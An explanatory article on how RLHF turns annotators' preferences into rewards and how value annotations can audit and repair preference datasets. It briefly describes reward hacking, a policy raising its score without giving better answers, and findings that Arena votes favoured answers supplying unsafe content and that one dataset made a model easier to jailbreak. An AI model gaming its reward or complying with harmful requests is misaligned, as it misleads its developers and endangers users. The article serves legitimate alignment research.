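# Using annotated preference data to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback

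## How does RLHF turn people's judgments into a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has written as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal reasonable. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents behind six families of language models, describes RLHF and its close relatives as the standard way to steer a model towards its developer's objectives.

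Annotators usually just mark one answer as better, and training uses little else. Several research groups have tried to also record which value an answer serves, how well it does on a named quality, why the annotator preferred it, or what the annotator values. Any label of this sort is a value annotation. The effect a value annotation can have depends on where it is used in training.

### From prompts to preference pairs

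RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions. Pre-training on web text has taught it to predict the next word, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has taught it to imitate example answers. Developers collect prompts, sample two or more answers to each, and ask annotators which they prefer. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

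*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, gives the usual reason for asking annotators to compare answers instead of writing them, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Lambert adds that the chosen answer is only better than the other one in its pair, and both may be wrong. He thinks the answers should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and comparisons between some other model's answers transfer less well.

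### The Bradley-Terry model

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for each answer. Preference pairs don't contain one, so a reward model supplies it. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's account of how it trained a family of reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from a model with 72 billion parameters and added a linear layer on top of its last hidden state.

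Nobody tells the reward model what score an answer deserves. It has only the annotators' choices to go on, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links choices to scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The probability that an annotator prefers $y^+$ is then

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

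where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the loss

$$L = -\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x),$$

averaged over all pairs.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the preference probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the probability of that choice would be 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability of the annotator's choice, which is 0.31 when the reward model agrees with the annotator and 0.69 when it disagrees. Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change it.

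Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 0.69, so a score has no natural zero. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one reward model to score several public preference datasets. On HH-RLHF, an early collection from Anthropic, the chosen answers averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. On a dataset from Arena, a public site where visitors vote between models' answers, the averages were 17.06 and 12.08. These averages are informative only for the gap within each dataset, and Chang and colleagues warn against using them to rank the datasets.

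### Training the policy on the score

The language model in training goes by the name of policy from here on. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No annotator takes part at this stage. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a policy that trains hard against it may find ways of raising the score without giving better answers, a failure known as reward hacking. The classic safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy $\pi$ then maximizes

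$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Use of this penalty varies, even within one company. Wang and colleagues removed it from their whole reinforcement learning pipeline. In the successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's team restored it for the RLHF stage, with a coefficient of 0.03, to protect the model's abilities in other domains.

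Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was for years the usual algorithm for this step. It trains an extra network to predict the score the policy can expect, and raises the probability of answers that score higher than predicted. It also clips each update, so that once a word's probability has changed by more than a set ratio, the batch stops pushing it further in that direction. According to the publisher Manning's summary of a textbook chapter on these algorithms, clipping often has little effect when there is only one update per batch, and the KL penalty is the main restraint on the policy.

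Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the extra network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their values of $A_i$ are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the best answer more probable and the worst less probable, while the two middle answers contribute nothing to the update. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, but this doesn't matter because the formula subtracts the group's mean. Wang and colleagues sampled 8 answers per prompt, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* sampled 16.

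In best-of-N, the policy generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy itself is not trained. This method multiplies the compute needed for every reply, but it lets researchers quickly see which kinds of answers a reward model scores highly.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method rests on a piece of algebra. The objective with the KL penalty has a known best solution, in which the policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score:

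$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a formula that contains only the policy and the frozen copy:

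$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The implied difference in score is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the loss is again 0.37. The policy's change from its starting point serves as the reward.

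DPO is simpler to run because it doesn't require scoring new answers, but this is also the objection to it. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning instead so that the reward would apply to the answers their policy was generating rather than to a fixed set of old pairs.

Experiments with a separate reward model can measure both the reward model and the policy, and success in one does not guarantee success in the other. Wang and colleagues chose their reward model using RewardBench, a public test of how well reward models rank answers. Reward models with low scores usually produced poorly aligned policies, but the one with the top score did not necessarily produce the best policy. DPO has no separate reward model to test, so only the policy's behavior can show whether the data helped.

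### Human judgments in current recipes

Developers now combine human preferences with two other sources of training signal. A language model can compare answers in place of the annotators, following instructions its developer has written. For some tasks, a program can check the answer directly, by comparing a number with the known solution or running a test on a piece of code.

It is hard to tell how much of the signal still comes from people. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Chalkidis found that developers disclosed the most about human feedback in 2022 and 2023 and much less since, while Meta and Alibaba acknowledge in their documents for Llama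 and Qwen that models generated most of the training data.

Wang and colleagues are more forthcoming than most. Their reward model learned from 82,000 preference pairs:

| Source | Pairs | What the data contain |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 10,000 | Human annotations on five attributes, from helpfulness to verbosity |
| HelpSteer3 | 36,000 | Human preferences on a scale from −3 to 3, without the ties |
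| Generated pairs | about 36,000 (the remainder) | A good answer from a weaker model against a bad answer from a stronger one |

If the bad answers in the generated pairs always came from the weaker model, the reward model could learn to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of judging its quality. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic, then gave the rewritten prompt to the stronger model. This produced a fluent answer to the wrong question, which served as the bad answer. Asking a strong model directly for subtle errors had not worked.

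Wang and colleagues put RLHF first in their sequence of reinforcement learning stages, before instruction following, mathematics and code, where automatic checks could provide the reward. They kept mathematics out of the RLHF prompts because a reward model judges it less reliably than a checker does; in early runs that included it, performance on a competition test fell by 2 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, RLHF raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, from 71.7 to 89.9, but the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys exact instructions about, for example, length and format, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. A later stage had to repair this drop. Wang and colleagues mainly blame overlap between the RLHF prompts and the test prompts, but they add that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict compliance, a trade-off that a single score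 does not show.

Chang and colleagues made RLHF the last of eight stages because they thought an easily gamed reward should have the least time to do harm. They took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF and used an openly available reward model to score the policy's answers. They commissioned no new annotation and did not use HH-RLHF's preference labels in training. Human judgment therefore reached the policy only through the data that other people had used to train the reward model.

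*Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring each for helpfulness and ranking them. NVIDIA's team used it to compare every pair among the 16 answers to each prompt, producing 120 written judgments. The reward model was trained on HelpSteer3, so its rewards still depend on human comparisons.

These are well-documented recipes from two companies, and they may not resemble what the developers of the largest closed models do. Both use preferences, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 8*, "when there is no right answer", and those are also the cases in which people's values differ.

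### What a bare preference label omits

Suppose a woman writes that her brother broke off contact with the family years ago, and asks whether to tell him that their mother is now seriously ill. Answer A advises her to tell him now, and answer B advises her to wait until the treatment is over. One annotator prefers A because an adult should have the facts and decide for himself, and another prefers A because a son belongs at his mother's bedside, but the dataset records an identical pair for each.

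The two reasons support different answers to the next prompt, which asks whether the sister should press her brother to visit when he knows and has decided not to. Respect for his choice is a reason to leave him alone, while family duty is a reason to insist. A reward model that has learned only "A over B" has no basis for choosing between these reasons, so its scores will depend on which one the rest of the data favors.

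Standard reward-model training also discards the strength of each preference. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to a binary label to train the reward model. The HelpSteer3 ratings in the NVIDIA mixture lose similar information. The standard loss uses the direction of a preference but not its size, so a hesitant annotator's choice counts as much as a certain one's.

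The score also loses information about the annotators. Suppose ten annotators see the pair and six choose A. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring A is 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41. The result would be the same whether all ten leaned slightly towards A or six firmly believed in telling the brother and four firmly believed in waiting. According to Lambert, the single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and even the interface used for the comparison.

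### Four kinds of value annotation

Value annotations restore some of this information. The four kinds differ in what the annotator (or a model in the annotator's place) records and where in the pipeline that record is useful.

| Kind | What it records for the example | Where it can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Value labels | Answer A serves autonomy, or family duty | Before training, when developers choose, balance or relabel pairs |
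| Attribute scores | Answer A rates 4 out of 5 for honesty and 2 for tact | In the reward model, which predicts several scores that developers then combine |
| Reasons or principles | "He should have the facts and decide for himself" | In a generative reward model's training text, or in a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging answers |
| Information about the annotator | This annotator ranks family loyalty above independence | In aggregation, the rule that turns several people's judgments into training labels, or as an extra input to the reward model |

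These kinds of annotation overlap. A written reason often names a value, and an attribute such as harmlessness is close to being a value itself. But HelpSteer2's attributes mostly describe the quality of a text, and an answer can be correct, coherent and brief and still promote a value that many readers reject.

The training method limits how developers can use annotations. A separate reward model can output several scores, or take a list of principles or a description of the annotator as input, and developers can change how they combine the scores without collecting the data again. Standard DPO has no separate reward model, but developers can use annotations to decide which pairs to train on, which answer counts as chosen and how much weight each pair gets, or include them as text in the prompt. With DPO, changing the balance between values after training generally requires training again.

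Only the annotators can report why they made a choice or what they care about, and most of them can't be reached once a dataset is finished. Value labels need only the text of the answers, so researchers can add them even to pairs that others collected years ago.

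## What can value labels reveal and repair in existing preference data?

HH-RLHF records which answers Anthropic's annotators preferred, but not why. By 2024, developers had downloaded it at least 109,200 times and used it to train or fine-tune more than 156 models. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), which reports these figures, was an early attempt to identify the values in the data. Five researchers read 6,501 exchanges from the dataset and labeled each with the single value they judged dominant.

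### Counting the values in a dataset

Obi and colleagues took their list of values from philosophy. They searched nine journals for the phrase "human value", kept the 120 articles that were relevant to AI and met their other criteria, identified one dominant value in each, and grouped these values into seven categories. All five researchers separately labeled the same 200 exchanges, and their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

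| Category | Share of exchanges | An exchange with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | A user asks where to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | A user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | A user announces a plan to rob a dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | A user asks for a racist comparison |
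| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | A user with anxiety wants to feel easier around people |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | A user asks for the fastest way to lose ten pounds |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | A user asks how to buy a slave |

Information seeking looks more like a kind of request than a value, and the other categories partly share this problem. The examples all differ in what the user asked for. Obi and colleagues define information seeking as the pursuit of information for immediate use and distinguish it from wisdom mainly by its urgency, so both definitions describe the user's needs. In the vaccination exchange, the assistant suggested a clinic in Binghamton, New York, without knowing where the user lived, but a better answer would have received the same label. An exchange about making society "less beneficial to women" is labeled civility and tolerance even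 though the chosen answer went along with the request.

The comparison between chosen and rejected answers suggests the same thing. Obi and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on their hand labels and used it to classify all 338,704 chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF. It assigned information seeking to 31.71 percent of the chosen texts and 31.82 percent of the rejected ones, and justice and rights to 1.76 percent of each. If the labels captured what annotators preferred, these shares should differ. The shares may also be similar because the classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair are identical up to the last answer, so in long conversations the classifier may never have reached the part that differs.

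The audit works better as a count of the situations a dataset covers. HH-RLHF contains few exchanges about rights, and WebGPT Comparisons, an OpenAI dataset labeled by the same classifier, contains almost none (0.04 percent). Either dataset would give a reward model little evidence about how people want such questions answered, whatever the annotators' values were.

### Asking which answer follows each principle

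A label has to compare the two answers if it is to explain a preference between them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared them on 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered rules for chatbots from the public. The principles include "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For every pair and every principle, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which answer followed the principle better, and allowed it to choose neither. The 21 labels on a pair then form one of three patterns:

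- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and no principle favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favor different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

In the case of the sick mother, a principle of honesty would favor telling the brother now, and a principle of sparing people distress would favor waiting. When principles conflict like this, the annotator's choice shows which one counted for more. Buyl and colleagues borrow the legal term "discretion" for the latitude annotators have in making these choices. In their view, annotators need discretion when principles conflict or don't favor either answer, but should not use it when there is a consensus among the principles. They define an annotator's arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs in which the annotator chose the answer that the principles did not favor.

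For conflicts they define the supremacy of principle $c$ over principle $c'$ as the probability that annotator $a$ sides with $c$ when the two favor different answers:

$$\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'}(a) = P\big(a \text{ sides with } c \mid c \text{ and } c' \text{ favor different answers}\big).$$

With 21 principles there are 210 such pairings, so they summarize them by fitting one priority weight per principle, such that

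$$\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'}(a) \approx \sigma(w_c - w_{c'}).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with principles competing in place of answers.

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose annotators also judged helpfulness and safety separately. Principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Where the principles agreed, the human label went against them in 28.9 percent of cases on HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF. No principle prevailed in every conflict. On HH-RLHF, annotators most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This pattern fits data collected with the aim of avoiding harm.

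The 28.9 percent is better read as the share of clear-cut pairs that the list of principles fails to explain, because "arbitrary" is too strong a word. Under the definition, one principle can make a consensus if the other twenty favor neither answer. Anthropic also largely left its crowdworkers to their own ideas of helpful and harmless, and they had not seen these 21 principles, which came later. A choice counts as arbitrary even if the annotator had a good reason that is missing from the list, or if GPT-4o misjudged it.

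The same measures work on models. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by priority for each annotator, human or machine, and counted the share of principle pairs that two annotators ranked in opposite order. Two reward models that they trained on the HH-RLHF labels differed from the human ranking on 14.3 and 20.5 percent of pairs. The policies they then trained against those reward models differed far more:

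| Model | Reward model trained on the labels | Policy before RLHF | Policy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 69.0% | 71.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 39.1% | 43.9% |

The reward models picked up most of the human ordering, but RLHF did not move the policies measurably closer to it, since the small increases are within the margin of error. This is weaker evidence about behavior than it seems, because Buyl and colleagues measured a policy by showing it two answers and asking which was better. A policy might learn to write answers that score well without becoming a better judge of other models' answers. The result does show that a developer can't tell whether a policy's own writing follows the annotators' priorities by asking it to compare answers.

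### Finding differences without a list

Labeling preference data with a list of principles can only reveal principles that someone thought to include. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead start from the answers and look for whatever distinguishes them.

An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. The difference between the two vectors, $e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$, represents how the answers differ, but people can't read it. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns a list of 32 features and rebuilds each difference from a few of them, about four for a typical pair. Because it uses so few at once, each feature tends to stand for something recognizable, such as one answer using emojis or refusing the request.

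The features have no names at this point, so for each one GPT-5 describes what distinguishes the answers in five pairs where the feature is strongly active. A smaller model then uses the description to mark which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

People's votes come in at the last step, a logistic regression:

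$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for the pair and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. The length term is included because annotators often prefer longer answers, and many features would otherwise just be proxies for length. Movva and colleagues use $\beta_j$ to calculate how much a feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred.

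The features show which preferences a dataset can measure, even before anyone votes, and the regression then shows which of those preferences the voters expressed. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can measure different preferences. PRISM sampled its answers independently from 21 models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and these differ in content, such as whether they bring up social justice. If two answers express nearly the same values, no label on the pair can show which values the annotator prefers.

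Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Besides HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and the votes from Arena, they used votes on Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and a mixture assembled for the Tulu 3 models. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
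| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| PRISM | Will not give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |
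| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

Arena's users and Anthropic's annotators have opposite preferences on harmful requests. Movva and colleagues examined Arena pairs with a strong refusal feature and found that users overwhelmingly voted against answers that rightly declined a toxic request and for the alternatives, which often supplied the unsafe content. Preferences about tone also differ between datasets, with flippant jokes helping an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurting it on HH-RLHF. Developers often pool such datasets, which trains the reward model on contradictory votes about the same feature.

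The sustainability result shows that a regression may not reveal what annotators value. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the answers mentioned sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it, so annotators were probably penalizing irrelevance. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers about home insulation, where it is relevant. HH-RLHF carries a similar risk, because a penalty on uncertain answers can teach a model to sound confident when its answer is uncertain.

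Because Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, Movva and colleagues could also measure which preferences vary most from person to person. Annotators differed most on whether responses should use paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred them. Learning a separate coefficient for each person on this one feature, from up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1 percent. The gain is small, but it doesn't require personalizing features about politics or values, which Movva and colleagues consider riskier to tailor to each user.

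### Labels written by language models

A model produced all the labels described so far, except those for the 6,501 exchanges that Obi and colleagues labeled by hand. This reliance on a model is the main weakness of the approach. If the model interprets "respect" or "harm" differently from the people who voted, the audit will reflect the model's interpretation instead of theirs.

Obi and colleagues checked 500 of their classifier's labels and judged 84 percent correct, but accuracy varied by category. The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was above 0.8 for five categories, 0.63 for empathy and 0.65 for well-being. The classifier also found justice and rights in 1.76 percent of HH-RLHF, compared with 3.12 percent in the hand labelers' sample, so its counts for the less common values deserve little weight.

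Buyl and colleagues describe the reliance on GPT-4o as a limitation, and one of their results shows why. When they asked GPT-4o for an overall preference, as they would an annotator, it went against the consensus on HH-RLHF in only 0.65 percent of pairs, which they attribute to GPT-4o having produced that consensus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it in 9.3 percent of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 percent, both well below the 28.9 percent for humans. The models may apply the principles more consistently than crowdworkers do, or they may share a reading of the principles that people don't, and agreement among language models can't settle which.

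Movva and colleagues report the most checks of their method. One uses the reasons that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices, which the method was not given. On 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4 percent of the reasons matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3 percent for four random inactive features. The 33.3 percent match rate shows that the judge was fairly lenient, but the gap is large. Three outside machine learning researchers also rated the 47 features that predicted preferences, and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

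Prediction is the only check that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the features. Using the features alone, Movva and colleagues predicted the human votes with an average AUC of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model trained on the full text reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. This is good evidence that the features capture real differences between answers, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5 named each feature correctly.

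A wrong label does more harm when a developer uses it to edit training data than when it is counted in an audit. In the audit it shifts a percentage slightly, but an edit based on it trains the mistake into the reward model.

### Filtering, relabeling and reweighting

Developers who find pairs they don't want a model to learn from can remove them, swap the chosen and rejected answers, or change the pairs' weight. Each option changes the loss differently. If $d = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$ is the score difference under the annotator's original choice, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$.

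Suppose an Arena user chose an unsafe answer over a refusal, and the reward model already scores the unsafe answer 0.8 higher. The last column gives the negative of the loss gradient with respect to $d$, which shows in which direction and how strongly training pushes $d$.

| Change | Loss for this pair | Push on $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | +0.31 |
| Filtering | 0 | 0 |
| Relabeling | $-\log\sigma(-d)$ | −0.69 |
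| Reweighting with $w = 0.5$ | $-w\log\sigma(d)$ | +0.16 |

Filtering keeps the reward model from learning the wrong preference from the pair, but the model then has to learn the right one from other pairs. Relabeling trains the model on the opposite preference, and it changes the model most when the model is most wrong. It also assumes the opposite choice was correct. If the refusal was needless, or both answers were bad, swapping them adds an error, while filtering would only lose one example. Reweighting can filter out a pair by giving it a weight of zero, but it can't reverse a preference unless weights can be negative.

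All of this carries over to DPO, where the edit acts on the policy directly.

Movva and colleagues tried relabeling the Arena votes against refusals. They ranked pairs by the strength of the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the strongest cases, and trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the result. Without the swaps, the reward model was right on 8.9 percent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, below the 25 percent that guessing would give. With 1,000 swaps, it was right on 46.2 percent. The paper's abstract reports this 37-percentage-point gain as "37%." Accuracy on the rest of the test, which includes mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error of the original.

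Just a thousand edits produced this large change because the feature identified the pairs responsible. But the repaired reward model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment also didn't train a policy on the new scores, so it gives no evidence that such a policy would refuse more toxic requests or keep answering harmless ones.

The same swaps change the rankings on Arena's leaderboard, which are based on users' votes. With the harmful votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who picks a model by its Arena rank is relying partly on the harmful votes.

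For evidence about policies, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits in the training data and tried to stop the model from learning them. They rewrote the answers to 5 percent of the SFT prompts to show a trait such as overconfidence or excessive formality. For 5 percent of the DPO prompts they wrote new pairs in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one did not. This was enough to give Llama-3.1-8B each of the five traits they tested. They then compared four countermeasures during training:

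- **Token filtering** removes the words that express the trait from the training signal.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$, where $s$ measures how strongly the answer shows the trait.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the trait, so that the model can attribute the trait to the instruction. The developer removes the instruction after training.
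- **Activation steering** shifts the model's internal representations towards the trait during training, which leaves less for training to add.

All four methods substantially reduced the traits, to varying degrees. Token filtering was less reliable for diffuse traits, presumably because no particular words make a response sound overconfident in general. Most values are diffuse, so deleting the offending words is unlikely to be enough. Bhalla and colleagues knew which trait they had planted, though, and someone repairing real data has to find it first. They report finding one in Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, where training made the model easier to jailbreak (to trick into breaking its safety rules) than it had been after SFT.

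Researchers can also use labels to build new training data, and one group has built 49 training sets that each promote a single value.

### Learning the weights from a target set

Relabeling and filtering depend on someone deciding which feature is harmful. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, instead give every training pair its own weight and let a small, trusted set of pairs determine the weights. The reward model trains on the weighted loss

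$$L^w = -\sum_i w_i \log\sigma(d_i),$$

and the aim is to choose the weights so that the resulting reward model does well on the trusted pairs, which they call the target set.

All weights start at 1. After the reward model has trained for a while, Driss and colleagues measure its loss $L'$ on the target set and calculate the metagradient, which is how much that loss would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more. This requires differentiating back through the training steps themselves. They then adjust the weights,

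$$w \leftarrow \big[\,w - \eta\, \nabla_w L'\,\big]_+,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the bracket sets any negative weight to zero. Pairs that helped on the target set now count for more and pairs that hurt count for less. Training continues with the new weights, and the cycle repeats over several full training runs. Earlier methods took a shortcut and looked back through only one training step at a time, which gave worse results in their tests.

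Driss and colleagues trained mainly on votes from Arena, using all 155,577 or a sample, sometimes mixed with other data. The reward model was usually small, with half a billion parameters. In one experiment, the target set contained preferences about science, mathematics and code, labeled by qualified people or automatic checkers. Ordinary training on all the Arena votes gave a loss of 0.663 on held-out pairs from this target set. Rating every pair a toss-up would have given 0.693, so the model had learned almost nothing about these subjects from the votes. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557. In a separate comparison, weighting the whole dataset gave 0.578, while the best method for selecting a subset gave 0.619.

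The learned weights also helped to combine human and machine judgments. Driss and colleagues mixed 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The mixture was no better than the human votes alone with equal weights, but it beat either source with learned weights. Developers who rely on labels from language models because human ones are expensive could use a few thousand human judgments in this way to find out which machine labels to trust.

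Learning the weights takes a lot of compute, but developers can reuse them. Weights learned with the small reward model also improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. Driss and colleagues trained a simple formula that computes a weight from the embeddings of the prompt and the two answers, and it worked on Arena votes it was not trained on.

None of these weights comes from a value label. A low weight shows that a pair was unhelpful for the target, but not why, and nobody can inspect 155,577 weights the way one can inspect a feature named "refuses the user's request". Values influence the weights through the choice of target set. Driss and colleagues chose their target sets for expertise, and in one case for how well the scores reproduced a ranking of models, but a developer could instead use pairs in which people had judged honesty or respect for a user's choices. The target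 set might not need to be large. With a fixed number of science and coding pairs, Driss and colleagues got the best results by setting aside 250 as the target and training on the rest.

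## Can a reward model score several values separately?

Annotators can rate each answer on several qualities instead of only choosing the better one. A multi-attribute reward model learns to predict these ratings, giving each answer one score per quality. Reinforcement learning still requires a single number, so the developer has to combine the scores using a formula that determines how much each quality counts.

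### From ratings to a reward

The last layer of the reward model outputs $K$ numbers instead of one, and training pulls each number towards the annotators' rating. If $a_k$ is the rating on attribute $k$ and $s_k(x,y)$ is the prediction, the loss for one answer is the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_k(x,y) - a_k\big)^2.$$

Suppose annotators gave an answer 4 for helpfulness and 2 for sensitivity, and the reward model predicts 3.5 and 3. The loss is the mean squared error, (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625. This loss doesn't need a second answer for comparison, and it preserves information about how much better one answer is than another.

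The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(x,y).$$

Suppose the sister from the earlier example has decided to tell her brother about their mother's illness and asks for help with the message. Answer A gives the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the visiting hours, but is blunt. Answer B is gentler and leaves out the visiting hours.

| | Helpfulness | Sensitivity | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with equal weights |
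|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

A wins whenever helpfulness carries more than two thirds of the total weight. Even perfectly accurate ratings would not settle whether helpfulness should carry that much weight, because that is a value judgment. The main early designs, from 2023 and 2024, differ in how this judgment is made.

### HelpSteer2's five attributes

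NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is a dataset of 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts come from a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness.

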